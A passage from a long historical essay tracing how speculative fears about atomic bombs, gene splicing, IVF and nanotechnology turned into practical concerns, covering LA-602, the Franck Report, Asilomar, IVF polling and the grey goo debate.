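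Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Teller, Emil Konopinski and a colleague assumed values that exaggerated the danger. For instance, they assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, although many such collisions would not cause a reaction. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but heating a large enough volume to the most worrying temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all its energy went into the air. In a fireball that large, light passing through the hot gas would also pick up energy from electrons and carry it off.

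Their Los Alamos report, LA-602, concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely to start at any temperature. It dates from 1946, a year after the first atomic test, although Hackaday places Teller and Konopinski's findings about six months before the test. The conclusion was slightly less final than later retellings suggest. The three physicists thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wanted more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

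This is the clearest case in the history of the bomb of a speculative concern becoming something people could calculate. In 1922 Aston could only say that the catastrophe was too improbable to consider. Two decades later, the people about to create the conditions for it had a reason to do the calculation and knew enough physics to do it. The feared outcome was the same, and the concern receded because they had an answer rather than because a more ordinary worry had replaced it.

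LA-602 also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might shake the earth and contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. The next year, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many bombs it would take to pollute the air. Fallout was still a speculative concern, since nobody had that many bombs.

### The Franck Report and international control

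By the spring of 1945 the bomb was nearly ready. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had solved most of their technical problems and, according to CERN Courier, had begun to discuss the world after the war. On 11 June a committee led by the physicist James Franck that included Szilard sent the government a secret report.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. It predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949. The committee feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement, and suggested first demonstrating the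 weapon in a desert or on a barren island.

The committee's proposals for control were highly practical. An international board could ration uranium ore, or inspectors could account for every pound mined. If negotiations failed, the committee saw no protection except scattering American industry and city dwellers so widely that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking. It proposed rules for tracking ore because it took seriously the prospect of total mutual destruction, which the same 16-page report describes.

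These questions became public in 1946. Scientists formed organisations and lobbied politicians, and the United States put a plan for international control to the United Nations, which never adopted it. A Social Science Research Council survey that year, described in *One Nation Underground*, found that 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb and two thirds expected another war. Yet three quarters said they did not worry about the bomb, because ordinary people could do nothing about it. Worry is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous people thought the bomb was. The historian Paul Boyer, who studied American reactions to the bomb, called the period's opinion data confusing and partly contradictory.

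### Fallout and the test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive dust over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout now threatened people even in peacetime. One component, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and lodged in children's bones and teeth.

In St Louis, dentists, doctors, librarians and school officials helped researchers collect baby teeth. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* reports that the survey gathered 300,000 teeth between 1958 and 1970. Strontium-90 in the teeth had increased significantly, most sharply during periods of heavy testing, although the city is more than a thousand miles from the Nevada test site. The organisation, an advocacy group, credits such evidence with persuading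 leaders to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, which ended American, British and Soviet tests above ground. But only the survey's early results could have influenced them, and the treaty also came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Strontium-90 from fallout was a practical concern because researchers could measure it, parents could understand it and governments could stop adding to it. As fallout took over the debate, people campaigned about both fallout and annihilation, which suggests that the practical concern did not displace the speculative one. Bertrand Russell, Linus Pauling and others attacked testing as part of a wider campaign against nuclear war. About 200,000 people joined antinuclear marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962, and by 1964 the number had reached half a million in 20 countries.

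Fear of nuclear war also followed events more closely than it followed the fallout debate. In early 1960 nuclear arms did not rank especially high among Americans' concerns. Two years later, during the Cuban crisis, war seemed possible at any moment. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, in Scientific American, describes its writer's visceral fear at the time. Researchers' interest also followed events. The number of surveys about nuclear weapons peaked after the first Soviet test, the development of the hydrogen bomb, the Cuban crisis and the test ban, and broadly matched the number of magazine articles on the subject. These counts do not show attention moving steadily away from the largest danger.

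From 1954 to 1963, fallout therefore added a practical concern to a debate that still included the destruction of whole countries, and it brought in new speakers such as dentists and parents. The years before that better fit the idea that speculative concerns turn into practical ones, because physicists turned the bombs Wells had imagined into questions about neutrons, censorship and uranium ore. The polling isn't good enough to show how the share of attention changed, so it may have shifted towards fallout even though the amount of worry about war did not fall.

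### What happened when the treaty came

In the United States, worries about fallout and annihilation faded together after the treaty, although it had dealt only with fallout. Replacement would instead predict that people stopped worrying about annihilation because fallout worried them more. Testing moved underground, while the number of weapons kept growing. Boyer, in remarks quoted by Studio C Chicago, thought that millions of Americans took the treaty and later arms talks as a sign that the authorities had the problem under control. He also pointed to the Vietnam War and Watergate, which came to dominate public attention. Writing in 1984, he considered whether a reduced danger had justified the calm. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* quotes him contrasting the treaties with the real world of nuclear weapons.

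This resembles the decline in Downs's attention cycle, but boredom explains only part of it. A practical success also seems to have reassured people about a larger danger that it did little to reduce, so their fear of war could return without any new invention. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* dates the revival to the late 1970s, when radioactive pollution from power stations had made people afraid again, peace groups no longer had the Vietnam War to campaign against, and tension with the Soviet Union had returned. Concern about reactor safety thus helped revive the fear of nuclear war. It had been a practical concern since 1939, when a *New York Times* columnist predicted that power plants would need shielding to protect their workers.

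## Gene splicing and IVF, 1969 to 1987

Two biological technologies went from prospect to practice in about ten years, compared with the thirty-two between Wells's imaginary atomic bombs and the real ones. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer reported that they could splice DNA from one organism into another and have bacteria copy it, and by the end of 1982 regulators had approved insulin that bacteria made from a human gene. In 1969 the physiologist Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilising human eggs in a dish. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978.

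Gene splicing and IVF both led people to ask whether scientists would soon be redesigning human beings, and both raised ordinary safety questions. With gene splicing, the scientists in charge decided to leave the question of redesigning humans for later.

### Scientists pause their own experiments

To splice a gene, a researcher joins foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, usually *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes one resulting fear, that bacteria carrying dangerous genes might escape and spread cancer. In the summer of 1973, researchers at a conference had two colleagues, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, write to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a study of the hazards. The journal *Science* printed their letter that September.

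The Academy's committee replied in July 1974 with a second letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the dangers. One type would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from cancer viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The 11 signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Most researchers observed the pause.

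Nobody had fallen ill from a gene-spliced organism, so the harm was hypothetical. But the concern was practical, because scientists could already do the experiments and could choose to stop.

### What Asilomar left off its agenda

The pause led to a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers mainly invited people who were doing or planning such experiments, and experts on the hazards. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes participants who were excited about uses such as making insulin but terrified that they might accidentally create new diseases.

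The organisers kept the discussion to that second subject, although one of the programme's five parts covered "ethical and legal concerns". In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a participant from outside science recalls that his task was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a "Frankenstein bug" escaped and hurt someone. His warning concerned accidents rather than whether anyone should alter human heredity. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, some participants wanted a broader agenda at the time, with public input on ethics and an explicit ban on developing biological weapons.

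The organisers knew that many attendees worried about weapons. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they excluded the subject because they expected it to provoke alarm, but justified this by saying that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. The statement accompanying the final declaration mentioned biological warfare only weakly. Meanwhile the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent three scientists to Asilomar, was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques. A popular account, California Curated's *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering*, says that participants did argue about weapons. Both accounts could be right if the arguments happened outside the official programme.

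The organisers excluded both weapons and the alteration of human embryos from the agenda, and how far off they seemed cannot be the only reason. Altering human embryos was well beyond anyone's ability in 1975, so people concerned with the next year's experiments might have set it aside without being told to. But a weapon was not obviously further off than an accident, since someone who could make a dangerous bacterium by mistake could also try to make one on purpose.

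Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy, criticised the choice in *Genetic Alchemy*, his 1982 history of the controversy. He argued that the scientists kept the decision among themselves by defining the problem as laboratory safety, although they had a stake in the research going ahead. The encyclopedia entry similarly says that because the problem was seen as technical, it seemed to call for technical experts, and so for scientists to govern themselves. Berg later defended the agenda, saying that the meeting had only a few days, had to settle whether work could resume, and could leave more distant applications until they were feasible.

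Berg's defence relies on how near each use of the technology was, which is reasonable for human genetic engineering but works less well for weapons. It also assumes that the larger questions can be addressed later, which Collingridge's dilemma gives reason to doubt. When many of the original leaders returned to Asilomar 25 years later, they agreed that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately narrowed it to safety. Krimsky agreed that they had narrowed it, but considered this a fault.

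People still discussed the excluded subject outside the meeting. Distillations describes a television debate in which the biologist Ethan Signer, sitting beside an exasperated Berg, warned that the technique could lead to "genetic engineering of people". Someone who studied only the conference papers would have missed this concern almost entirely.

### How containment worked

The participants voted to let most experiments resume, as long as the precautions matched the estimated risk. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines. The guidelines required two kinds of barrier at once.

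The physical barrier had four levels:

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory with good habits, such as disinfecting benches and not sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth.
- P2 added warning signs, restricted entry and safety cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air.
- P3 required controlled access and lower air pressure inside than outside, so that air leaked in rather than out.
- P4 was for the most dangerous work, with airlocks, sealed cabinets, changes of clothing, showers and treatment of all waste.

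The biological barrier was the bacterium itself. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and survived poorly in the human gut. EK2 required a strain weakened so that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required a strain that had also passed tests in animals or people. The first approved EK2 strain, which Roy Curtiss developed in Alabama, needed nutrients missing from the gut, and bile salts killed it.

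The required combination depended on the source of the DNA. DNA from primates, including humans, generally needed P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, so a more secure laboratory could make up for a less thoroughly tested bacterium. DNA from cold-blooded animals needed only P2 with EK2. The rules were stricter for primate DNA because tissue from our closest relatives was considered the most likely to carry viruses that infect us.

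Within three years of the first letter, the fear of a man-made epidemic had turned into practical questions about ratings, approved strains and safety committees.

### Cambridge, and the relaxation of the rules

The NIH guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money, and some people who lived near laboratories were not satisfied with them. In 1976 Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council imposed a moratorium on P3 and P4 work and appointed a board of residents to investigate. Most of the members were not scientists, and Krimsky was one of the members. After hearing months of evidence from both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with extra precautions. The council passed a law in February allowing it on those terms.

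Here laypeople took over a decision that Asilomar had left to experts, but the subject stayed the same. The council had asked the board only whether the research could harm public health in the city, so the scope of the debate was once again fixed in advance.

NIH then relaxed its guidelines, substantially from the end of 1978 and again in the early 1980s, when it exempted most experiments with K-12. Specialists who met in 1977 had concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic strain. In government experiments, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The historian Susan Wright has argued that scientific competition and commercial pressure also drove the relaxation. But much of the original worry faded because, as with the fear of igniting the atmosphere, people had tested it and the results were reassuring. The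 tests did not address human genetic engineering or weapons.

### The case against IVF before anyone had done it

No organising committee controlled the debate about IVF. In January 1971 Watson told a congressional panel that fertilising human eggs in the laboratory could lead to cloning people, and that he expected a human clone within 20 to 50 years. That period ended in 2021 without a confirmed case. He also worried that the procedure might damage babies, and suggested, perhaps to provoke discussion, that doctors should have the right to end the life of a baby born grossly abnormal.

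Leon Kass, a biologist and philosopher, and Paul Ramsey, a theologian, published their criticisms of IVF in 1971 and 1972. LeRoy Walters later set out their arguments in a survey included as an appendix to *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report by the American government's Ethics Advisory Board. Kass and Ramsey argued that nobody should try a procedure on people until laboratory work had shown the likely risks, and that animal experiments could never rule out some harms to a child, such as intellectual disability. If both premises are true, the first attempt is always wrong, however much research comes before it. Ramsey added that the child could not consent to the experiment. Edwards replied that no child consents to being conceived, and that Ramsey's principle would forbid giving a pregnant woman a sleeping pill.

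They also objected to IVF itself. Kass thought making babies in laboratories would degrade parenthood, even if the babies were perfect. He argued that infertility was not strictly a disease, and that IVF left the woman as infertile as before. Edwards answered that insulin, false teeth and spectacles do not cure anything either. Kass and Ramsey also saw IVF as a large step towards complete laboratory control of reproduction.

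Walters listed 12 issues in the ethical literature on IVF up to August 1978, in order of how often they came up. The risk to the child was first, followed by the moral status of the embryo and whether anyone needed IVF. Long-term social consequences came fourth and naturalness ninth, although these writers are often remembered for their grand warnings. Compensation for injuries and the use of scarce medical resources were last. Safety led the debate before IVF had produced a child, so the usual claim that concerns become practical as a technology gets nearer is only partly right here. It fits compensation and resources better, since one would expect those subjects to grow once clinics opened.

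Interest also rose and fell with the prospects of success. The board's main report, also titled *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), notes that little new ethical writing appeared between 1975 and the middle of 1978. Officials had paid the subject less attention partly because they did not expect a successful pregnancy soon. In 1975 they did require the board to review any application for federal money, but the government appointed no board until 1977, so the rule worked as a ban. According to the sociologist Bernard Barber, in a paper in the appendix, the *Hastings Center Report*, a leading journal of medical ethics, had published no article on human IVF in eight years. After Louise Brown's birth, the board held 11 public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions. The birth increased debate about every objection,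 old and new, and brought in people who had never had a reason to write about IVF.

### What the polls asked

Two polls seem to show Americans moving from opposition to IVF to acceptance of it. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans agreed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth of the first IVF baby, Gallup found 60% in favour of IVF, 27% opposed and 13% with no opinion.

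The two questions were very different. Gallup first explained how doctors had fertilised a woman's egg with her husband's sperm and returned it to her womb. It then said that some people opposed the operation because they felt it was "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise couldn't. Respondents chose the view closer to their own. Gallup did not mention discarded embryos, safety or cloning. Without a poll that used the same words before and after the birth, nobody can say how many people changed their minds.

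A Harris survey of 1,501 American women in the same week shows how much depends on the question:

| Question put to the women, August 1978 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do you approve of the procedure? | 52% yes, 24% no, 24% unsure |
| Should married couples who cannot otherwise have children be able to use it? | 85% yes |
| Should single women who cannot have children be able to use it? | 22% yes |
| Should it wait for more tests on birth defects? | 63% wait, 24% available now |
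| May doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one? | 45% yes, 40% no |
| Would you want to pick your baby's characteristics before birth? | 27% yes, 69% no |

The Ethics Advisory Board reported the 85% as a sign that women approved even more strongly than Gallup's sample, but did not mention that only 52% of the same women said they approved. A person can dislike a procedure and still think others should be free to use it.

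Among the women who disapproved, 47% said the procedure was unnatural, the most common reason. Ethicists had ranked that objection ninth. Comparing professional articles from before the birth with opinion polls from after it would therefore seem to show a sudden rise in concern about naturalness just as the technology arrived, but only because the two sources reflect the views of different groups.

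Later polls are easier to compare. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, a series of Australian surveys, found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. But the series began after the first births, when support was already high. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, complains in *Happy Birthday Louise* that people facing opposition to cloning and "designer babies" have rewritten this history. If the public had hated IVF and then accepted it, today's objections might look equally temporary. The 1978 polls support the group's complaint, although the 1969 poll suggests there was some hostility to overcome.

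### Fourteen days

The board concluded in May 1979 that IVF research could be ethically acceptable. It sorted the feared consequences partly by how likely they were. It considered human cloning and animal-human hybrids uncertain or remote, and thought laws could deal with surrogate mothers. It would let researchers keep embryos in the laboratory for no more than 14 days, and transfer embryos only for married couples using their own eggs and sperm.

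Britain went further towards permanent regulation. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984 and proposed a licensing authority for clinics and research, which Parliament created in 1990. It also recommended a 14-day limit on research on any embryo. The first trace of the body's axis appears at about 14 days, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three of the committee's 16 members would have banned embryo research altogether.

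The 14-day limit gave inspectors a workable rule to check, but it did not settle what an embryo is. A person who believes that human life deserves protection from conception has no reason to accept the limit, and Warnock's committee did not claim to have refuted that view. The dispute continued, and in 1987 the Vatican again condemned human IVF, as it had in 1956.

Clinics meanwhile had practical problems. Edwards and his colleague Patrick Steptoe had achieved four pregnancies from 32 attempted embryo transfers, and two of the four ended in miscarriage. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer 2003) put a couple's chance of conceiving at still only about one in four, 25 years after the first birth. To improve the odds, doctors often transferred several embryos at once. By the late 1990s, more than a third of American IVF deliveries were of twins or more, who are more likely to be born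 early and in poor health. Transferring one embryo at a time has since reduced the problem. This danger came from how clinics used IVF and was not among Walters's 12 issues.

Access, however, was an old concern. In 1978, the critics André Hellegers and Richard McCormick warned that poor women would probably be unable to use IVF centres, even though they had blocked fallopian tubes more often than richer women. The concern attracted little notice until IVF treatment became available.

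### Where the early objections went

Experience did more than argument to answer the safety objection to IVF. IVF has led to more than ten million births, and most of the children are healthy. Studies have found a modestly higher rate of birth defects, which may be partly due to the parents' infertility. These results don't refute Ramsey's moral argument, because they came from the experiment he thought was wrong, but few people now make that argument against IVF.

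The objection that IVF is unnatural mostly faded without being answered, as Hanson says the worry about human dignity did, but the objection about embryos persisted. In a May 2024 Gallup poll reported by the Illinois Baptist, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable but only 49% said the same of destroying unused embryos. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that a quarter of adults favoured making such destruction illegal, about a third opposed this and four in ten did neither. In February 2024, 46 years after the first IVF birth, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law. The ruling turned a long-standing moral question into one of legal liability, and several clinics stopped treatment for fear of being sued.

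Walters also listed the techniques that supporters and opponents expected to follow IVF. Several have arrived.

| Expected in the 1970s | What happened |
|---|---|
| Donated eggs and embryos | First births by 1984, now routine in many countries |
| Surrogate mothers for another woman's embryo | First births in the mid-1980s, legal in some places and banned in others |
| Embryo banks | First birth from a frozen embryo in 1984 |
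| Choosing embryos by sex or genetic defects | First births in 1990, now common for serious inherited diseases |
| Cloning a person | No confirmed case, though a cloned sheep was born in 1996 |
| Altering an embryo's genes | Edited twins born in China in 2018, and their maker imprisoned |
| Growing a fetus entirely outside the body | Not achieved |

As each technique came into use, the strongest objections tended to concentrate on techniques not yet in use. By 1987, 58% of Americans accepted surrogacy in at least some circumstances, according to a poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Favor Surrogacy, but Not for Convenience, Survey Finds*. But in Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998), 63% thought cloning a bad idea even as a way to give infertile couples more embryos, and 86% opposed using it to give parents a twin at a later date. In 1997, after the birth of the cloned sheep, Kass also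 turned to human cloning, arguing against it in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. Much of his case repeated the one he had made against IVF, including the claim that manufacture was replacing procreation.

Support for genetic choice also depended on its use. In a 1992 Harris poll reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, 66% of Americans approved of changing genes to stop children inheriting a usually nonfatal disease, but only 42% approved of it to make children more intelligent.

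In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began selling parents predictions of each embryo's future health and intelligence, based on the small effects of many genes. Critics dispute how much these scores can predict, and clinics have to decide whether to act on them. Parents choosing between embryos in 2026 face a version of the question that only 27% of women said yes to in 1978.

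Editing embryos is at an earlier stage. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on using it to make babies. Later that year, a start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether it could be done safely. Since the end of 2015, Congress has repeatedly barred American regulators from considering a trial. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?*, named after the main editing tool, uses IVF to show how fears of new medical technology can fade, but the history of IVF gives as much reason to expect that people will attach some of those fears to something else.

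## Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2011

Nanotechnology seems a better fit than atomic energy, gene splicing or IVF for the claim that concerns become practical as a technology gets nearer. In 1986 an engineer warned that microscopic machines, which nobody could build, might consume the living world. By 2008 toxicologists were testing whether a new material that companies were already making could harm people the way asbestos does. However, campaigners were worried about the new materials before alarm about the machines peaked, and the machines never accounted for most of the press coverage. The machines and the materials were also different technologies that shared a name.

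### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would build objects by putting atoms in place. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything big enough to see. But if it could build almost anything, it could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion of them. With enough raw materials, they would outweigh the earth in less than two days.

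Assemblers that needed special chemicals would quickly run out of them, so the danger came from assemblers that could use ordinary matter. If these escaped, they might turn plants and animals into more assemblers. In *Nanotechnology perceptions*, a review of research on press coverage and public opinion, Leinonen and Kivisaari (2010) credit Drexler with coining the name "grey goo" for this outcome.

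The idea reached many more people in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might make them without rare materials. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

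In the same year Robert Freitas, who shared Drexler's expectations, tried to calculate how fast grey goo could spread. Machines that take matter apart give off heat, so people would soon notice fast ones. Freitas estimated that machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume all life. Wartime physicists had made a similar calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but they were about to set off a real bomb. Freitas had to guess the abilities of a machine that nobody knew how to build, so his calculation made the concern more precise but did not make it practical.

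### The alarm of 2003

In August 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, held workshops at a United Nations summit in Johannesburg. Lorenzet (2012) recounts in *Fear of being irrelevant?* that the group called for a moratorium on the use of nanomaterials, which have particles or internal structures so small that the material may behave differently than it does in bulk. The concern was practical because manufacturers were already putting nanomaterials into products such as sunscreen.

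In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published three months later, a swarm of tiny robots escapes from a factory in the Nevada desert and hunts people. In April 2003, a British newspaper reported the views of the Prince of Wales under the headline "Charles: 'Grey Goo' Threat to the World", and other papers spent days speculating about what he thought. The prince wrote the following year that he had never used the phrase and did not believe in such robots. Physics World reported that he instead feared a disaster like thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. The public figure most closely associated with grey goo was therefore worried about people being exposed to poorly tested products.

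*Nano threats and challenges*, a July 2003 editorial in Physics World, blamed *Prey* for starting the alarm. It called some public fears reasonable, such as those about the unknown effects of nanoparticles, but said that scientists considered grey goo ridiculous. Scientists themselves feared that the public would reject nanotechnology as many Europeans had rejected genetically modified food.

### The 2004 report and Drexler's retreat

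The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Many participants at a workshop for the study thought that self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Some experts there wanted more work on the dangers of nanoparticles instead. However, the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, had written in a book that grey goo would break no known law of physics, according to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?* But engineers cannot build many of the things that physics allows, so Rees could be right without grey goo being a realistic danger.

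The Royal Society's final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, appeared on 29 July 2004. It called for immediate research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for regulation to limit people's exposure to them. One member of the panel called grey goo "science fiction", according to Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution*, and the panel was just as dismissive of the hope that nanotechnology would eliminate cancer. The panel also warned against releasing large quantities of nanoparticles to clean up pollution.

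Campaigners were pleased. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big business, claimed that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had expected the scientists to declare nanotechnology safe, but that they had instead vindicated the technology's critics.

Drexler changed his position that year and said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that self-replicating machines would be inefficient and unnecessary for manufacturing, so nobody was likely to develop them. The two men's greatest concern was now another speculative danger, non-replicating weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, rather than the toxicity of particles. They thought these weapons would be easier to build than self-replicating machines and more likely to attract money.

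Grey goo therefore lost support for reasons unrelated to how near the technology seemed. Many experts thought it impossible, and the best-known writer on it decided that nobody would have a reason to build it.

### Nanotubes and asbestos

The practical concern about nanoparticles drew on experience with asbestos. Asbestos fibres can reach the mesothelium, the thin membrane around the lungs and other organs, and cause a cancer there decades later. Long fibres cause most of the damage, partly because the immune cells that clear away debris cannot swallow them whole. A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder. It is light and very strong, and some nanotubes are as long, thin and durable as asbestos fibres.

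Poland, Duffin and Kinloch (2008), in *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity*, tested whether the resemblance mattered by comparing the two materials directly. According to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, the researchers injected mice with low doses of long or short asbestos fibres, or of one of four nanotube samples, two long and two short. The injections went into the abdominal cavity, which the mesothelium also lines. The researchers then washed out the cavity and examined the fluid and tissue. Long fibres of either material caused strong inflammation and granulomas, which are scar-like clumps of immune cells.

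Because they also tested short nanotubes, the researchers could separate the effect of shape from that of the material. If carbon nanotubes were harmful at any length, the short ones should have caused similar damage, but they did not. This suggested that manufacturers might reduce the danger by making shorter tubes, and that employers should keep long ones out of the air.

But Poland and colleagues called the work a pilot study. They injected the fibres, so they could not show whether enough of the nanotubes that people inhaled at work would reach the mesothelium to do harm. The mice showed only early signs of the kind of damage that asbestos causes, not cancer.

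### What the newspapers covered

If grey goo dominated the discussion until toxicity replaced it, the change should be visible in newspapers. Leinonen and Kivisaari summarise four studies of press coverage, by Stephens, Fitzgerald, te Kulve, and Anderson and colleagues. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* reports two more, one by the media analyst Andrew Laing and one by Sharon Friedman and Brenda Egolf.

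| Study | Publications and years | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens | American and foreign newspapers, 1992–2004 | 350 articles, 76% of them American | In American papers, scientific discoveries and projects were the most common theme |
| Fitzgerald | American print media, 1998–2005 | 570 articles | 479 mentions of benefits, 121 of risks or costs |
| Te Kulve | Five Dutch newspapers, 1992–2005 | 237 articles | Utopian and dystopian visions gained attention in the same years as discussion of risks |
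| Anderson and colleagues | 18 British national newspapers, April 2003–June 2004 | 344 articles | Science fiction and popular culture was as common a theme as scientific discovery |
| Laing | 12 American publications, 2004 | Just over one substantial item a month per publication | 71% of items gave a benefit, 24% a risk |
| Friedman and Egolf | American and British newspapers and newswires, 2000–2004 | 121 articles about health and environmental risks | 48% of American and 44% of British headlines were negative |

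Grey goo came closest to dominating newspaper coverage in Britain in 2003 and 2004. Even there, scientific discovery was as common a theme as science fiction, and business stories were more common than stories about Prince Charles. Science fiction and the prince together therefore accounted for at most about half of the articles, and many of those may have said little about grey goo. Stories about the prince also came in a short burst, while stories about discoveries appeared throughout the period. Coverage was also thin, with 344 articles in 18 newspapers over 15 months, so each paper averaged little more than one a month.

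American readers saw even less alarm. The risk Laing found most often was that investors might lose money. In Fitzgerald's sample, the most common risks were new health problems and environmental damage. Although grey goo was the best-known part of the nanotechnology debate, it never made up most of it.

Newspaper coverage changed over time, but not as the claim predicts. Stephens found that the share of articles about scientific discoveries was much lower in 2004 than in the period up to 2002, as coverage grew and took in more subjects. Dutch newspapers gave little attention to either grand visions or risks from 2000 to 2002 and more to both from 2003 to 2005, so practical concerns were added to speculative ones instead of replacing them. Later studies reviewed in *Food nanotechnology in the news* (Dudo, Choi and Scheufele, 2010) found more coverage of health, regulation and risk. Practical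 concerns therefore grew, but mostly in space previously given to laboratory news and general benefits.

In a 2004 survey, 80% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Lorenzet also shows that the word's share of Google searches fell over the following years, though the number of searches for it may not have fallen, because people were using Google far more by 2012.

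### "If and then"

Philosophers moved in a different direction from newspapers, and speculation was still thriving among them in 2009, five years after the Royal Society's report. Interest in the ethics of nanotechnology grew quickly after 2003, when three researchers in Toronto warned that ethics was falling behind the science. By 2009 the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) complained that most of this work was too futuristic. They wrote that ethicists discussed machines that could read thoughts but mostly overlooked an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease, in which electrodes in the brain can also alter a patient's mood and personality.

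Nordmann had set out the underlying objection in 2007. He accepted that if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he objected to the conclusion that anyone who doubted such research today was already complicit in murder, because it assumed without evidence that the research would succeed. Nordmann called this the "if and then" syndrome and thought both supporters and opponents of new technology made this mistake.

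Nordmann described several ways in which people lose sight of the "if". One is to assume that a trend will continue. In 2002, paralysed patients could use brain signals to send a computer 2 bits a minute, and a few years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, patients might at this rate communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Another is to shift the burden of proof. Bostrom had argued that nobody could rule out machines with human-level intelligence by 2050, so people should consider the possibility. Nordmann thought that being unable to rule something out was a poor reason to plan for it. He contrasted this with global warming, where people had checked that the trend was real before deciding what to do.

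Nordmann wanted ethicists to stop asking what the future would bring and instead ask why anyone should now accept a particular promise about it. The Soft Machines blog post *Against nanoethics* took up his argument against Drexler's vision and its promised age of abundance.

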